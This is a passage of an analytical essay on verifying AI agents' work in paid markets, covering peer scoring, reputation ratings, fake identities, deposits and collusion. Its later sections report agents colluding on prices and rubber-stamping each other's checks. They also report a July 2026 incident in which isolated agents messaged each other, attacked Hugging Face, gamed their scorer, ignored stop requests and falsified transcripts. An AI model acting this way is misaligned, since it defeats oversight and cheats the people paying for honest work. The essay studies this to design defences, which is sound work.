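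$$\Delta_{ij}=P(\text{answers } i \text{ and } j \text{ on the same item})-P(i)\,P(j).$$

Their Correlated Agreement rule counts two answers as matching whenever $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive, and subtracts matches on different items as before. They prove that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and that ignoring the items pays strictly less. Workers can still merge answers carelessly without being penalized. If "monkey" and "ape" are each positively related to the same answers, a worker who reports "monkey" for both earns just as much.

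Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other on 104 questions. The simple matching rule requires every pair of different grades to be negatively related. About a third of the questions with three possible grades met that condition, but none of those with four or five did. The requester can estimate the signs of $\Delta$ from the answers themselves if there are many items, so 10,000 contracts would suit the method well.

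### A cue that every agent can read

The proofs so far assume that workers can learn nothing about an item except the answer the requester wants. But a contract also has a page count, a typeface and a supplier's name. Suppose half of the contracts renew and half have an even number of pages, with no relation between the two. Two agents both answer "yes" when the page count is even and "no" when it is odd. The table gives the payments under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

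| Two agents | Match on the same contract | Match on different contracts | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right 80% of the time, independent mistakes | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Right 90% and 80% of the time, independent mistakes | 74% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Both right 90% of the time, independent mistakes | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Both always answer "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both answer by page count | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
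| Copies of one model, right 80% of the time | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The page counters are wrong about half of the contracts and earn nearly three times as much as the careful readers in the first row. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no scheme can rule this out if it uses only workers' reports and doesn't depend on knowing the statistical pattern of careful answers in advance. Suppose such a scheme pays careful readers more than page counters in one market. In another market, the two groups' answer patterns could be swapped. Because pay depends only on the answers, the scheme would pay the page counters more there. If careful reading takes any extra effort, every worker will prefer the cue even when the pay is equal.

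Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that honesty still earns the most if the intended answer is more strongly shared, and varies more between items, than any cue. A cue that only 10% of contracts have earns 0.18 even if the agents read it perfectly, which is no more than two agents earn by reading carefully and being right 80% of the time. A requester could also remove cues such as page numbers and formatting. However, Gao and colleagues note that workers can create a cue that divides the items evenly by hashing each item's description (converting the text into a number with a fixed formula). Few people would bother, but a program can do it in a fraction of a second.

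Strangers would still have to settle on the same formula, and an arbitrary one is an unlikely choice without communication. Shared models seem to me<br>

 the more likely problem, because copies of one model agree without any arrangement. In the table, two copies that are right 80% of the time earn more than two independent agents that are right 90% of the time. If most of an operator's peers run the popular model, switching to a better, independent one would cut its pay from 0.50 to 0.24. Peer scores can thus push operators towards the same model, which makes voting less useful as well.

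Models from different developers also get this bonus, but a smaller one. Two judges that are each right 92% of the time would score 0.35 each if their mistakes were independent. They would score 0.44 each with the error correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among leading models.

### Experiments with people

Results with human workers are mixed. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had people play a repeated peer-prediction game online, and the players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Most players were truthful when their pay didn't depend on a peer score, so the scheme made them less honest. Faltings, Pu and Tran didn't see this coordination in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014). Shnayder and colleagues point out that the task in that study had many possible answers, which makes it harder for workers to settle on the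 same one without talking.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the Bayesian truth serum in a 2012 survey that asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices. Respondents admitted to more of these practices when their truth-serum scores determined the size of a donation to charity. This is encouraging for surveys, but the psychologists already knew their answers, so the study didn't test whether the scoring stops workers from skipping the reading a task requires.

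### Peer scores for language models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used peer scores to improve models' factual accuracy. One model answers questions, and several others judge whether each answer is correct. For each pair of judges, the method counts how often both say "correct", both say "incorrect", or they split each way. It then computes a determinant:

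$$(\text{both correct})\times(\text{both incorrect})-(\text{first split})\times(\text{second split}).$$

The method scores each judge on two separate halves of the questions and multiplies the results. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores zero. The judges adjust their verdicts to raise their scores, and their majority verdict guides the model that answers the questions. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods on three sets of exam and science questions, and models with 7 billion parameters matched or beat some with 65 billion.

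The method keeps each judge's behaviour close to a starting point that Chen and colleagues take to be truthful, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that would rather use a cue. The determinant doesn't discourage using one. With evenly split answers, counted as shares of the questions, two independent judges who are right 80% of the time score $0.34^2-0.16^2=0.09$ on each half. Two judges who follow the same perfect cue score $0.5^2=0.25$. Multiplying the halves gives the cue-followers a score nearly eight times as high.

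Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored whole written answers, including the reasoning. A separate "expert" model estimates how probable agent $t$'s answer is, first on its own and then after reading agent $s$'s answer. Agent $s$ scores

$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t).$$

The idea is that someone who understands a problem, even without knowing the correct answer, can help predict what others will write about it, including their mistakes.

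Qiu and colleagues tried this on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary model judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

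They also claim that peer scores resist deception better when the expert is much weaker than the agents. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores still worked when the agents were more than 100 times the expert's size. They argue that a weak expert can't solve the problem and must rely on the answer it is shown, so a misleading answer does more damage to its forecast and earns a lower score.

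The detailed results are more mixed. When two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered, one honestly and one deceptively, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy higher on 79% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%, and a 7-billion-parameter one on 74%. Peer scores also correlated weakly with whether an individual answer was correct, at 0.19 with the best expert and −0.16 with the largest, compared with 0.24 for the largest ordinary judge. Averaged by subject, scores tracked accuracy well in mathematics (0.80) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02).

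The theory behind the claim covers honesty, not correctness. An agent counts as honest if it reports its own answer, even if every other agent makes the same mistake. Two agents with the same misconception make each other's answers easier to predict, so both should score well. A weak expert is also less likely to notice the mistake, because it relies more on what it reads. When agents and experts start from different beliefs, Qiu and colleagues' guarantee requires many of them, with beliefs drawn independently from one population. Models trained on much of the same text are unlikely to meet that condition.

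The guarantee also holds only when a single agent deceives. In a test with four agents and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception lowered an agent's score when one agent deceived but raised it when two or three did. With a 360-million-parameter expert, agents still scored higher by being honest when two of the four deceived, but the results were mixed when three did.

To check whether peer scores merely reward resemblance to an honest majority, Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with models from different developers and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive agents. The pattern held. It also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. This is good evidence that peer scoring works against a lone deceiver, at least among the older and mostly small models they used, but it doesn't address honest agents that make the same mistake. Qiu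 and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, which would at least reveal an expert whose scores favor worse answers.

### Adding a few known answers

Dasgupta and Ghosh show that honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each item has even a tiny chance of being read by a trusted worker, whose answers can be treated as known. When everyone else always says "yes", a careful reader earns 0 from being scored against them, the same as for always saying "yes", so a small chance of being scored against the trusted worker makes careful reading the better choice.

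Page counting is harder to stop because an operator that abandons the cue gives up 0.50 points. Suppose a lawyer checks a share $g$ of the contracts, and the orchestrator scores agents on those contracts against the lawyer instead of a peer. On each checked contract, a careful agent that is right 80% of the time earns $0.80-0.50=0.30$ points, and a page counter earns 0. Assume a point is worth $1 and careful reading costs an extra 2 cents per contract. If the requester pays a flat fee for unchecked contracts, careful reading is more profitable when $0.30g>0.02$, or when the lawyer checks more than about 7%. If the requester pays peer scores on them instead, the lawyer must check 55% for operators to earn more when all read carefully than when all count pages. The lawyer must check 65% for a single operator to earn more by reading carefully while the others keep counting pages.

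Raising the value of a point reduces the 7% towards zero, but the 55% never falls below half. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that, for every peer-prediction scheme of this kind they knew of, spot checks with flat pay need no more known answers than spot checks with peer scores, and usually give a stronger guarantee. Their proof concerns the worst case, in which workers can find a perfect cue and all switch to it. Peer scores may still be of some use to a requester who thinks this unlikely, but the case for basing most of the pay on them is weak.

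These scores are better used to decide whose work the lawyer should check. Gao and colleagues suggest making the chance of a check depend on the workers' reports. If most pairs of agents agree on about 70% of contracts and one pair agrees on all of them, that pair may be excellent, or they may be copies of each other or agents that only count pages. Having the lawyer check twenty contracts would normally be enough to tell excellent agents from page counters, who would get about ten wrong.

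In 2015, de Alfaro and colleagues proposed another way to combine checking with peer comparison, for students who grade each other. Teachers check the students at the top of a hierarchy, and students at each lower level earn marks by agreeing with the level above. In the contract review, the lawyer could audit a few reference agents, which would then reread part of every other agent's batch. This would suit a job split among many small operators, each with too few contracts for an audit of its own. Agents would earn nothing by counting pages, because the reference agents have to satisfy the lawyer. But if a reference agent is right 90% of the time, an agent that never makes a mistake earns 0.40 points, while a copy of the reference agent earns 0.50. Rotating the reference agents among different developers' models would reduce the copy's advantage.

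## Reputation, identity and competition on price

An operator that reads only 500 contracts gives the lawyer little to audit, but it may have done similar work for fifty other requesters. A platform can combine the results of these jobs into a rating, which helps the next requester choose among agents it has never hired.

### Turning results into a rating

The simplest rating is an average of all past scores, but it responds slowly when an agent's quality changes. Suppose an agent has averaged 0.95 out of 1 over 1,000 jobs, and its operator switches to a cheaper model that averages 0.80. After another 100 jobs, the agent's rating is still 0.94.

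AI-Work, the simulated gig economy that Chiu and colleagues built, uses a formula that gives old results less weight, known as a discounted Beta rating. For each agent and type of task, the platform keeps a running total of good work, $r$, and of bad work, $s$. After a job of quality $y$, between 0 and 1, it updates them:

$$r \leftarrow \lambda r + y,\qquad s \leftarrow \lambda s + (1-y),\qquad \text{rating}=\frac{r+Wa}{r+s+W}.$$

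The forgetting factor $\lambda$ reduces the weight of old evidence each time a new result arrives. The number $a$ is the average of all agents' recent scores on that type of task, and it counts as $W$ jobs' worth of evidence. An agent with no results therefore starts at $a$. The table shows one agent under the default settings, $\lambda=0.5$ and $W=1$, with $a$ held at 0.5 for simplicity.

| Job | Quality | $r$ | $s$ | Rating |
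|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.58 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.39 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

With $\lambda=0.5$, one bad job almost cancels three good ones, because the total weight of the evidence never exceeds two jobs' worth. With $\lambda=0.85$, the limit is 6.7 jobs. The same bad job would then lower the reputation of an established agent that had always scored 0.9 from 0.85 to 0.76, compared with a fall from 0.77 to 0.53 at $\lambda=0.5$. A lower $\lambda$ means that reputation reflects a change of model within a few jobs, but it also lets an operator hide a bad result with a few good ones.

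### AI-Work, a simulated job market

Up to 16 jobs appear in each of AI-Work's 100 rounds, four from each of four types, with budgets of roughly $4 to $10. An agent can bid on up to five jobs and win at most three, or it can skip the round and train, which raises its hidden skill at one type of task. It sees who won earlier jobs and how they were rated, but not what rivals bid. The platform ranks the bids by

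$$\text{rating}^{0.6}\times\left(\frac{\text{budget}}{\text{price}}\right)^{0.4},$$

with a little randomness added. Under this rule, an agent rated 0.6 has to bid 35% less than one rated 0.8 to be equally attractive.

Chiu and colleagues ran eight language models, all now old, against two fixed bidding rules ten times. GPT-OSS-120B earned the largest share of all pay, 15.0%, mainly by bidding low, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget. GPT-5 earned 14.2%, and GLM-4.5, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek 3.1 and Kimi K2 each earned between 9.6% and 13.0%. The fixed rules earned 7.1% and 5.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick earned 3.7%. Results varied so much between runs that the order of the leading models is unreliable.

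Skill at bidding mattered as well as ratings. In another experiment, all the language-model agents ran on GPT-5. Those told to assess their own abilities, study their rivals and plan ahead each earned 14.3% of the pay, compared with 9.7% for agents with ordinary step-by-step prompts. Yet the two groups' best ratings were almost the same, at 4.7 and 4.6 stars out of 5.

Under the market's standard contract, the winner receives its full bid however well it does the job. When the researchers instead multiplied the pay by the quality of the work, average client utility, a measure of how well the market served its clients, rose from 0.31 to 0.66, with gains in all ten versions of the market they tried. Agents trained in 24% of rounds instead of 19%, but in the last ten rounds training increased in only four of the ten versions. Much of the gain in utility may simply come from clients paying less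 for mediocre work.

Showing agents the previous round's winning prices led them to undercut each other. In the last ten rounds, winning bids averaged 61% of the budget, compared with 71% when prices were hidden, and the direction was again the same in every version. In the main experiment, agents also trained less when they could see prices, but late in the game this was true in only five of the ten versions.

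Low prices do little harm in AI-Work because an agent spends nothing extra to do a job well. In the contract review, however, a full reading costs 3 cents and a skim costs 1 cent. Suppose careful agents are right 98% of the time and skimming agents 90%, and their ratings match these rates exactly. Under AI-Work's ranking rule, a careful agent can charge only $(0.98/0.90)^{1.5}=1.14$ times as much as a skimming one. If competition pushes the skimmers' price down to 1.2 cents, the careful agent has to charge less than 1.4 cents and loses money on every contract. Reducing the weight on price from 0.4 to 0.1 would let it charge 2.6 cents, which is still less than the 3 cents a full reading costs.

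So price competition can drive out careful work even when the ratings are perfectly accurate. The rule treats 98% and 90% as similar, although the skimming agent makes five times as many mistakes. A requester could avoid this by adding the expected cost of mistakes to each bid. Even at $2 per mistake, the skimmer's extra mistakes cost 16 cents per contract, far more than the 2 cents it saves.

Agents that can run many jobs at once may also take most of the market. Chiu and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every agent gets an equal share and close to 1 if one agent gets everything. In a market of 100 agents that acted at random, the coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, because different agents led in different types. The effect was smaller in a market of 64 language models, where going from 4 types to 16 lowered the coefficient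 from 0.66 to 0.57. These results are a reason to rate agents separately on renewal clauses and fee tables, although each rating would then rest on fewer jobs.

### When nobody knows the quality

AI-Work's ratings are informative because the simulation supplies the quality of every job. In the main experiments, the program draws a score close to the agent's hidden skill and enters it in the rating, without the agent doing any work. AI-Work also includes real puzzles, such as decoding ciphers, but the program has the solutions. The simulation therefore can't show whether ratings reflect quality when clients struggle to judge it. It also can't show whether agents would put in less effort after winning a job, since quality depends only on skill. Chiu and colleagues also leave out disputes, manipulated feedback and collusion.

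A client that hires an agent to review contracts would miss most of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the client discovers one mistake in twenty, when an unexpected invoice arrives. An agent that is wrong on 10% of contracts would then appear to be right on 99.5% of them, and one that is wrong on 2% would appear to be right on 99.9%. Ratings based on random audits would separate the two agents much better. But the client pays for the audit, while its competitors get most of the benefit of a more accurate rating, so the platform would probably have to share the cost.

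### Inflated and fake ratings

Ratings tend to bunch near the top on sites where people hire people, a pattern that Filippas, Horton and Golden called reputation inflation in 2018. Clients gain little by posting a harsh review of someone they won't hire again. The problem is likely to be worse among AI agents, because clients overlook more mistakes and the reviewer may be a program.

In ERC-8004's public registry of ratings, anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate the agent without having hired it. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of faking a rating at about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains they studied. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated fakes, depending on the blockchain. On Base, discarding those reviewers' ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents with no ratings.

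The registry also has no fixed rating scale. Some clients rate out of 5 and others out of 100, and 730 entries on Base were revenue figures. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Raising an agent's average is just as easy. *AgentValve* (2026) cites the same study's finding that one top rating lifts the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

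AI-Work's formula accepts only scores between 0 and 1, but fake scores are still effective because it gives little weight to older scores. An agent that always scores 0.2 has a rating of 0.30. Three fake perfect scores would raise this to 0.77, the same rating as an honest agent that always scores 0.9, and would cost about 17 cents at Ethereum's prices.

An operator can pay itself for work and then rate itself, even if a platform accepts ratings only from paying customers. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, propose rating sellers from each buyer's point of view, using chains of payments that link a seller to the buyer's existing trusted network. Payments among an attacker's own accounts then have little effect on the ratings unless real buyers connect to them. They tested this on records of 66 million payments, simulating attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating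 the ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method based on the choices of similar buyers. However, a first-time buyer has no such network, and proof that somebody paid for the work doesn't show that the answers were right.

### New names and multiple names

A bad rating deters misconduct only if its owner has to keep it. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in 2001, when online traders could already drop a damaged name and return under a new one. The usual defence is to distrust newcomers, which penalises honest ones for other people's misconduct. AI-Work's formula is more lenient and starts a new agent at the average for its type of task, but any agent with a below-average rating therefore gains by registering again.

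A person who starts over under a new name has to build a new record by hand. An agent's operator can register names automatically, keep spare ones in reserve and build up their records with easy jobs, completing hundreds a day if there is enough demand. The operator may also be able to buy a good record, because an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer. An operator that already has a good record can profit from it by keeping the name and switching to a cheaper model.

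One owner can also use many names at once. Douceur named this the Sybil attack in 2002 and argued that it is almost impossible to prevent unless a central authority vouches for identities. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates it in a market with twelve sellers of used cars and twelve buyers that run on leading language models. A hidden owner controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. The owner took less than 5% of revenue when it controlled three sellers and 10% to 17% when it controlled nine. With nine, the buyers also became so cautious that they made about six bids per round instead of ten.

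The buyers rated sellers after each purchase. Honest sellers' ratings stayed near the maximum while the fakes' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers didn't consistently use this difference when choosing a seller. Adding software around one of the models cut the fakes' share of revenue by about 30% in the market with six fakes. An owner who dropped each name as soon as its rating fell would presumably have done better than these fakes did. A single owner's many names can also outvote the honest agents on a panel, which the next section discusses.

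### Registration, disclosure and deposits

Hadfield and Koh discuss requiring every agent that enters contracts to be registered to a legally accountable person or company. An orchestrator could then count fifty names registered to one company as one supplier, and a ban would apply to all of them. Companies can set up subsidiaries, so registration makes a new name more expensive but not impossible to get. Hadfield and Koh mainly doubt whether owners should answer for behaviour they could not foresee or control, which is covered in the later section on liability. They also ask how long a bad record should last. Permanent blacklisting is harsh if the breach was an accident, and some economic models suggest that erasing old records can stop buyers from concentrating on a few agents with long, favourable histories.

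Tomašev and colleagues describe technical tools for the same purpose. A marketplace could sign a digital credential stating, for instance, that an agent had completed certain jobs, and the agent could present it elsewhere. A buyer can verify that nobody has altered the credential, but still has to trust the marketplace that issued it. Another tool, proof of personhood, uses evidence such as an iris scan to show that a distinct human is behind an account. They suggest it mainly for distributing benefits fairly. Because one person can run many agents, it would limit fake names only if the platform also tied every agent to its owner's one verified account.

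Registration identifies the owner but not the model. Operators could also disclose which model version, instructions and tools an agent uses, and report every change. After a change, the platform could give the old results less weight and audit a few dozen new ones. It could also pool the results of all agents that run on the same version, and warn an orchestrator that its five agents share a model. These disclosures are hard to verify, since the tests described earlier often miss subtle substitutions. If operators lost their rating with every declared update, some would hide updates or delay real improvements.

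A deposit gives an operator something to lose even if its name is worthless. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an operator that can either keep working honestly or take what it can and restart under a new name. A better reputation attracts more orders, which gives the operator more to lose but also more to steal, so the model makes the deposit proportional to the value of the orders.

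If a contract review pays $1,000, an honest operator that spends $300 on reading makes a profit of $700. A dishonest operator that returns invented answers and then spends $1 on a new name makes $999. Cheating therefore earns $299 more on this job, so the deposit has to exceed $299 to deter it, and has to be slightly higher still if tying up money is costly for the honest operator. Future business can replace some or all of the deposit, but only if the new name would take a long time to win the same orders.

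This assumes that the requester always detects the fraud and can take the deposit. Skimming saves the operator only $200, but is harder to detect. If the requester catches one skimmer in five, the deposit has to exceed $1,000, the full price of the job. Somebody must also decide when the operator forfeits it. If audits wrongly fail a careful agent 5% of the time, its operator loses an average of $50 per job. A small operator may also not have $1,000 to set aside.

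## When workers communicate or act together

Votes, ratings and deposits all depend on somebody noticing bad work, and comparing workers' answers is the cheapest way to notice it. The comparison is of little use if the workers didn't answer independently, and even on Mechanical Turk, many workers were in touch with each other.

### What crowd workers told each other

For *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray and colleagues (2016) interviewed 118 crowd workers in India and surveyed 1,364 workers in India and the United States. They also posted a 25-cent task on Mechanical Turk that asked people to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. It drew 4,856 responses. About 41% of these workers found the task through an online forum, and 36% found it by searching Mechanical Turk. On days when more than 100 people did the task, 55% came from forums.

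Most of the contact was harmless or useful. Workers warned each other about scams, phoned friends when a well-paid task appeared and taught newcomers how to search. But some of it would have surprised a requester. One man, whose papers showed an old address, rented a stranger's account for 20% of his earnings. A married couple passed tasks to each other depending on who was better at them. This probably improved the answers, but it meant neither account's record reflected one person's work. Roughly 10% of those surveyed said they asked a forum or a friend when they didn't understand the instructions. If the explanation was wrong, they would all have made the same mistake.

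Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, tried to map all the contacts among Mechanical Turk workers. Workers who took the $1 task chose a nickname, swapped nicknames with any workers they knew, and entered the ones they received. They needed the other person's nickname to add a link, and their pay didn't depend on the number of links. Of the 10,354 workers who took part, 13.4% had at least one link and 59.1% used a forum. The true number of contacts was probably higher, since some workers won't have bothered to swap nicknames.

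The network had 5,268 links, or about one for every 10,000 possible pairs, so five workers drawn at random would include a linked pair only about once in a thousand draws. But on the main Reddit forum, linked workers tended to do the task on the same day. Among linked users of that forum, a worker had links to 4.9% of those who did the task on the same day and 0.5% of those who did it on another day. A requester who gives each item to the first five workers who accept it may get five people who read the same post.

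Neither study measured whether workers shared answers, although Yin and colleagues raise the possibility. Gray and colleagues suggest separating tasks that people may do together from those that need independent answers, and telling workers which is which.

### What coordination does to each check

AI agents can act together in several ways. One operator can run many accounts, since new identities are easy to create. Separate operators, or their agents, can exchange messages and agree on what to answer. Agents can also settle into the same habit without exchanging messages, because each learns what earns a reward.

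Suppose five agents read each contract, half of the contracts renew, and careful agents are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. The orchestrator takes a majority vote and pays each agent using Dasgupta and Ghosh's peer-scoring rule, which compares the agent with one of the other four, chosen at random. The table shows what happens if three of the five act together.

| What the three agents do | Vote is right | Wrong on gold questions | Points for each of the three |
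|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and separately | 94% | 20% | 0.18 |
| One operator reads each contract once and submits the answer three times | 80% | 20% | 0.34 |
| Three operators agree to answer by page count | 50% | 50%, or 20% if they can pick out the gold questions | 0.25 |
| Without messages, all three drift into always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Gold questions can't detect the operator in the second row, because the reading is genuine. The operator collects 30 cents for a reading that cost 3 cents, and the requester pays for three opinions but gets one. The peer score also nearly doubles.

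Gold questions catch the page counters unless the operators compare their batches. Suppose the orchestrator puts the same 25 gold contracts in every batch of 500 and sends each of the other contracts to only one operator. Two operators can then identify the gold contracts by finding the ones their batches share. They can read those carefully and skip the rest, and no penalty for failing gold questions will deter them. Using different gold contracts in each of 20 batches would prevent this, but the lawyer would have to read 500 contracts instead of 25, which would take about 83 hours.

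The peer score helps hold the group of page counters together. A member who goes back to careful reading scores 0 against the two remaining page counters and 0.18 against each honest agent, so its average falls from 0.25 points to 0.09. A price cartel, by contrast, is often unstable because each member can gain by undercutting the others.

Agents acting together need a majority to decide every vote, such as three out of five, but smaller groups can still do a lot of damage. If one agent on a panel of five deliberately gives the wrong answer on certain contracts, the panel is right on 82% of them, and if two do so, it is right on 51%. Weighting votes by estimated accuracy, as Dawid-Skene does, can make this worse, since it may let two accounts with one owner overrule the other three agents.

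### Coordination without messages

Most experiments on coordination between AI agents concern prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses a common design, in which two agents sell competing products and repeatedly set prices. They can't write to each other, but each sees the market history and keeps its own notes.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one such market, two agents instructed to maximise long-run profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. When both sought only immediate profit, prices were about competitive. Among sellers maximising long-run profit, the markup was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one lowered the two-agent markup only to 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Pairing a language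 model with a simpler learning algorithm lowered it to between 2% and 8%.

Agents may collude without their operator intending it. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that tuning agents' instructions for profit made their high prices more stable, including in markets they hadn't been tuned on. Agents that can talk to each other may not need to learn to collude gradually. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents with a chat channel and no instruction to cooperate agreed at the outset to fix prices in one experiment, and followed a leader's price increases in another.

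If five agents read each of the 10,000 contracts at 10 cents per reading, the competitive price is $5,000. A 22% markup would add $1,100 but wouldn't make any answer wrong. Such a markup may be unlikely in a crowded market like AI-Work, where agents undercut each other once they could see the winning prices.

Agents that check each other's work are a more serious concern for quality. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that each tested a piece of code and then accepted or rejected the other's result. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log, but the log never fitted within the message limit, so the rules always required rejection. However, agents were rewarded according to whether their verdict matched the true quality of the work, and accepting usually earned a higher reward. In a similar experiment in *PROVE* (2026), one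 agent had written itself a note by the fourth round: "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing".

Cahyono took 45 pairs that had learned to accept each other's work, 15 for each of three models, and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A notice that rewards have stopped | Both agents still accepted in 56%, 97% or 100% of rounds, depending on the model |
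| A penalty, with a message naming the violation | Both accepted in 19%, 82% or 86% of rounds |
| One agent's memory erased, no more rewards | The newcomer always rejected, but its partner still accepted 56% to 99% of the time |
| One agent replaced by a different model, rewards continue | Mutual acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs |
| Both memories erased, no more rewards | Neither agent accepted again |
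| Complete logs allowed, with faulty work planted | Agents accepted only 2 of 135 faulty results |

Collusion may be too strong a word for most of this, because in 36 of the 45 pairs the agents never made an explicit agreement. They were rewarded for ignoring a rule they couldn't follow, and Cahyono accepts that ignoring it was a reasonable adaptation at first. All 45 pairs had picked up the habit within ten rounds, so it may be less persistent in others. Still, a requester could easily create the same conditions. If 95% of the answers are right and a checking agent receives only "renews: yes", approving everything earns the reward 95% of the time. The last row of the table suggests fixing this by giving the checker the clause and the trace as well as the answer.

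### The July 2026 incident

The largest known case of AI agents acting together without permission happened inside OpenAI. In July 2026, the company ran tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written jointly with the independent evaluator METR.

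Much of the joint work was aimed at the automated scorer, the program that determined whether an agent had passed. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires. Agents assigned one of these programs looked for a general way to make the scorer pass them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already worked out the answers it required. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

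The agents divided up the work. While it was active, one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the message board. Some agents risked their own chance of passing to run experiments whose results would help the others. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on penalties, since the deterrence condition assumes that a worker cares about its own loss. But agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to stop, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents read the board and refused to take part.

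OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to collaborate. Agents had left each other messages during training as early as May. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system for other reasons, which erased the messages. About a day after the tests resumed, agents had set up a new message board. A team had noticed some of the messaging in late May, but the leaders who handled the July security response didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

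The investigators had six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at activity from 7 to 13 July. They had records of just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week, but they couldn't run the main model themselves and didn't study how its training had produced the behaviour. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although about 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI paid no fee but supplied about $400,000 of computing credits, and it could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

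The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of their transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small test, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. A requester who plans to settle disputes with traces should therefore keep them where the agent can't change them.

The incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale when their developer believes they are isolated, and that they may direct the effort at whatever grades them. But it happened in an evaluation at one company, with reduced safeguards and no competing operators, prices or payments. About 95% of the agents ran on a single research model. The incident therefore doesn't show how often agents from rival companies would cooperate, and they would presumably have less reason to.

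### Why agreement is weak evidence of collusion

Two agents that agree on almost every contract may be copying each other, but they may also both be very accurate, or make the same mistakes because they were trained similarly. Suppose 2% of the pairs of operators in a market copy each other's answers, another 20% run the same model independently, and the two kinds of pair look identical in the results. Then only 2 in 22 suspicious pairs, or about 9%, are colluding. A platform that banned all of them would mostly punish operators for choosing a popular model.

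Evidence that shared training can't explain is more useful than agreement between agents. The orchestrator could send two agents versions of the same contract with different annual fees, say $12,000 and $13,000. An agent that reports the fee from the version it never received must have got it from somewhere else. Operators can pass this test by reading both versions, but that removes the main reason to copy, which is to avoid the reading. The test won't expose agents that share a habit without communicating, but ordinary gold questions can catch them if the habit leads to wrong answers. Payments between operators, or company registers that show they have the same owner, are also better evidence than agreement.

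### Making coordination harder

Assigning contracts at random makes it harder for a group to place three members on the same panel. If one operator controls 20% of the accounts in a large pool, it gets a majority on about 6% of five-agent panels, or roughly 580 of the 10,000 contracts. With eleven agents per contract, it gets a majority on about 120. Random assignment also helps peer scoring, because it matches page counters with mostly honest peers. Page counters must make up more than 36% of the pool before they earn more than they would if everyone read carefully.

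An operator can weaken random assignment by adding accounts. Against 1,000 honest accounts, 250 accounts give the operator 20% of the pool, and about 670 give it 40% of the pool and a majority on about 32% of five-agent panels. Random assignment therefore needs to draw operators rather than accounts, which requires some proof of who owns each account. Even then, separate ownership doesn't guarantee reliable checking. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that having five independent sellers matters more than having models of different sizes, but Cahyono's agents went back to accepting work without reading it even when their partners came from other developers.

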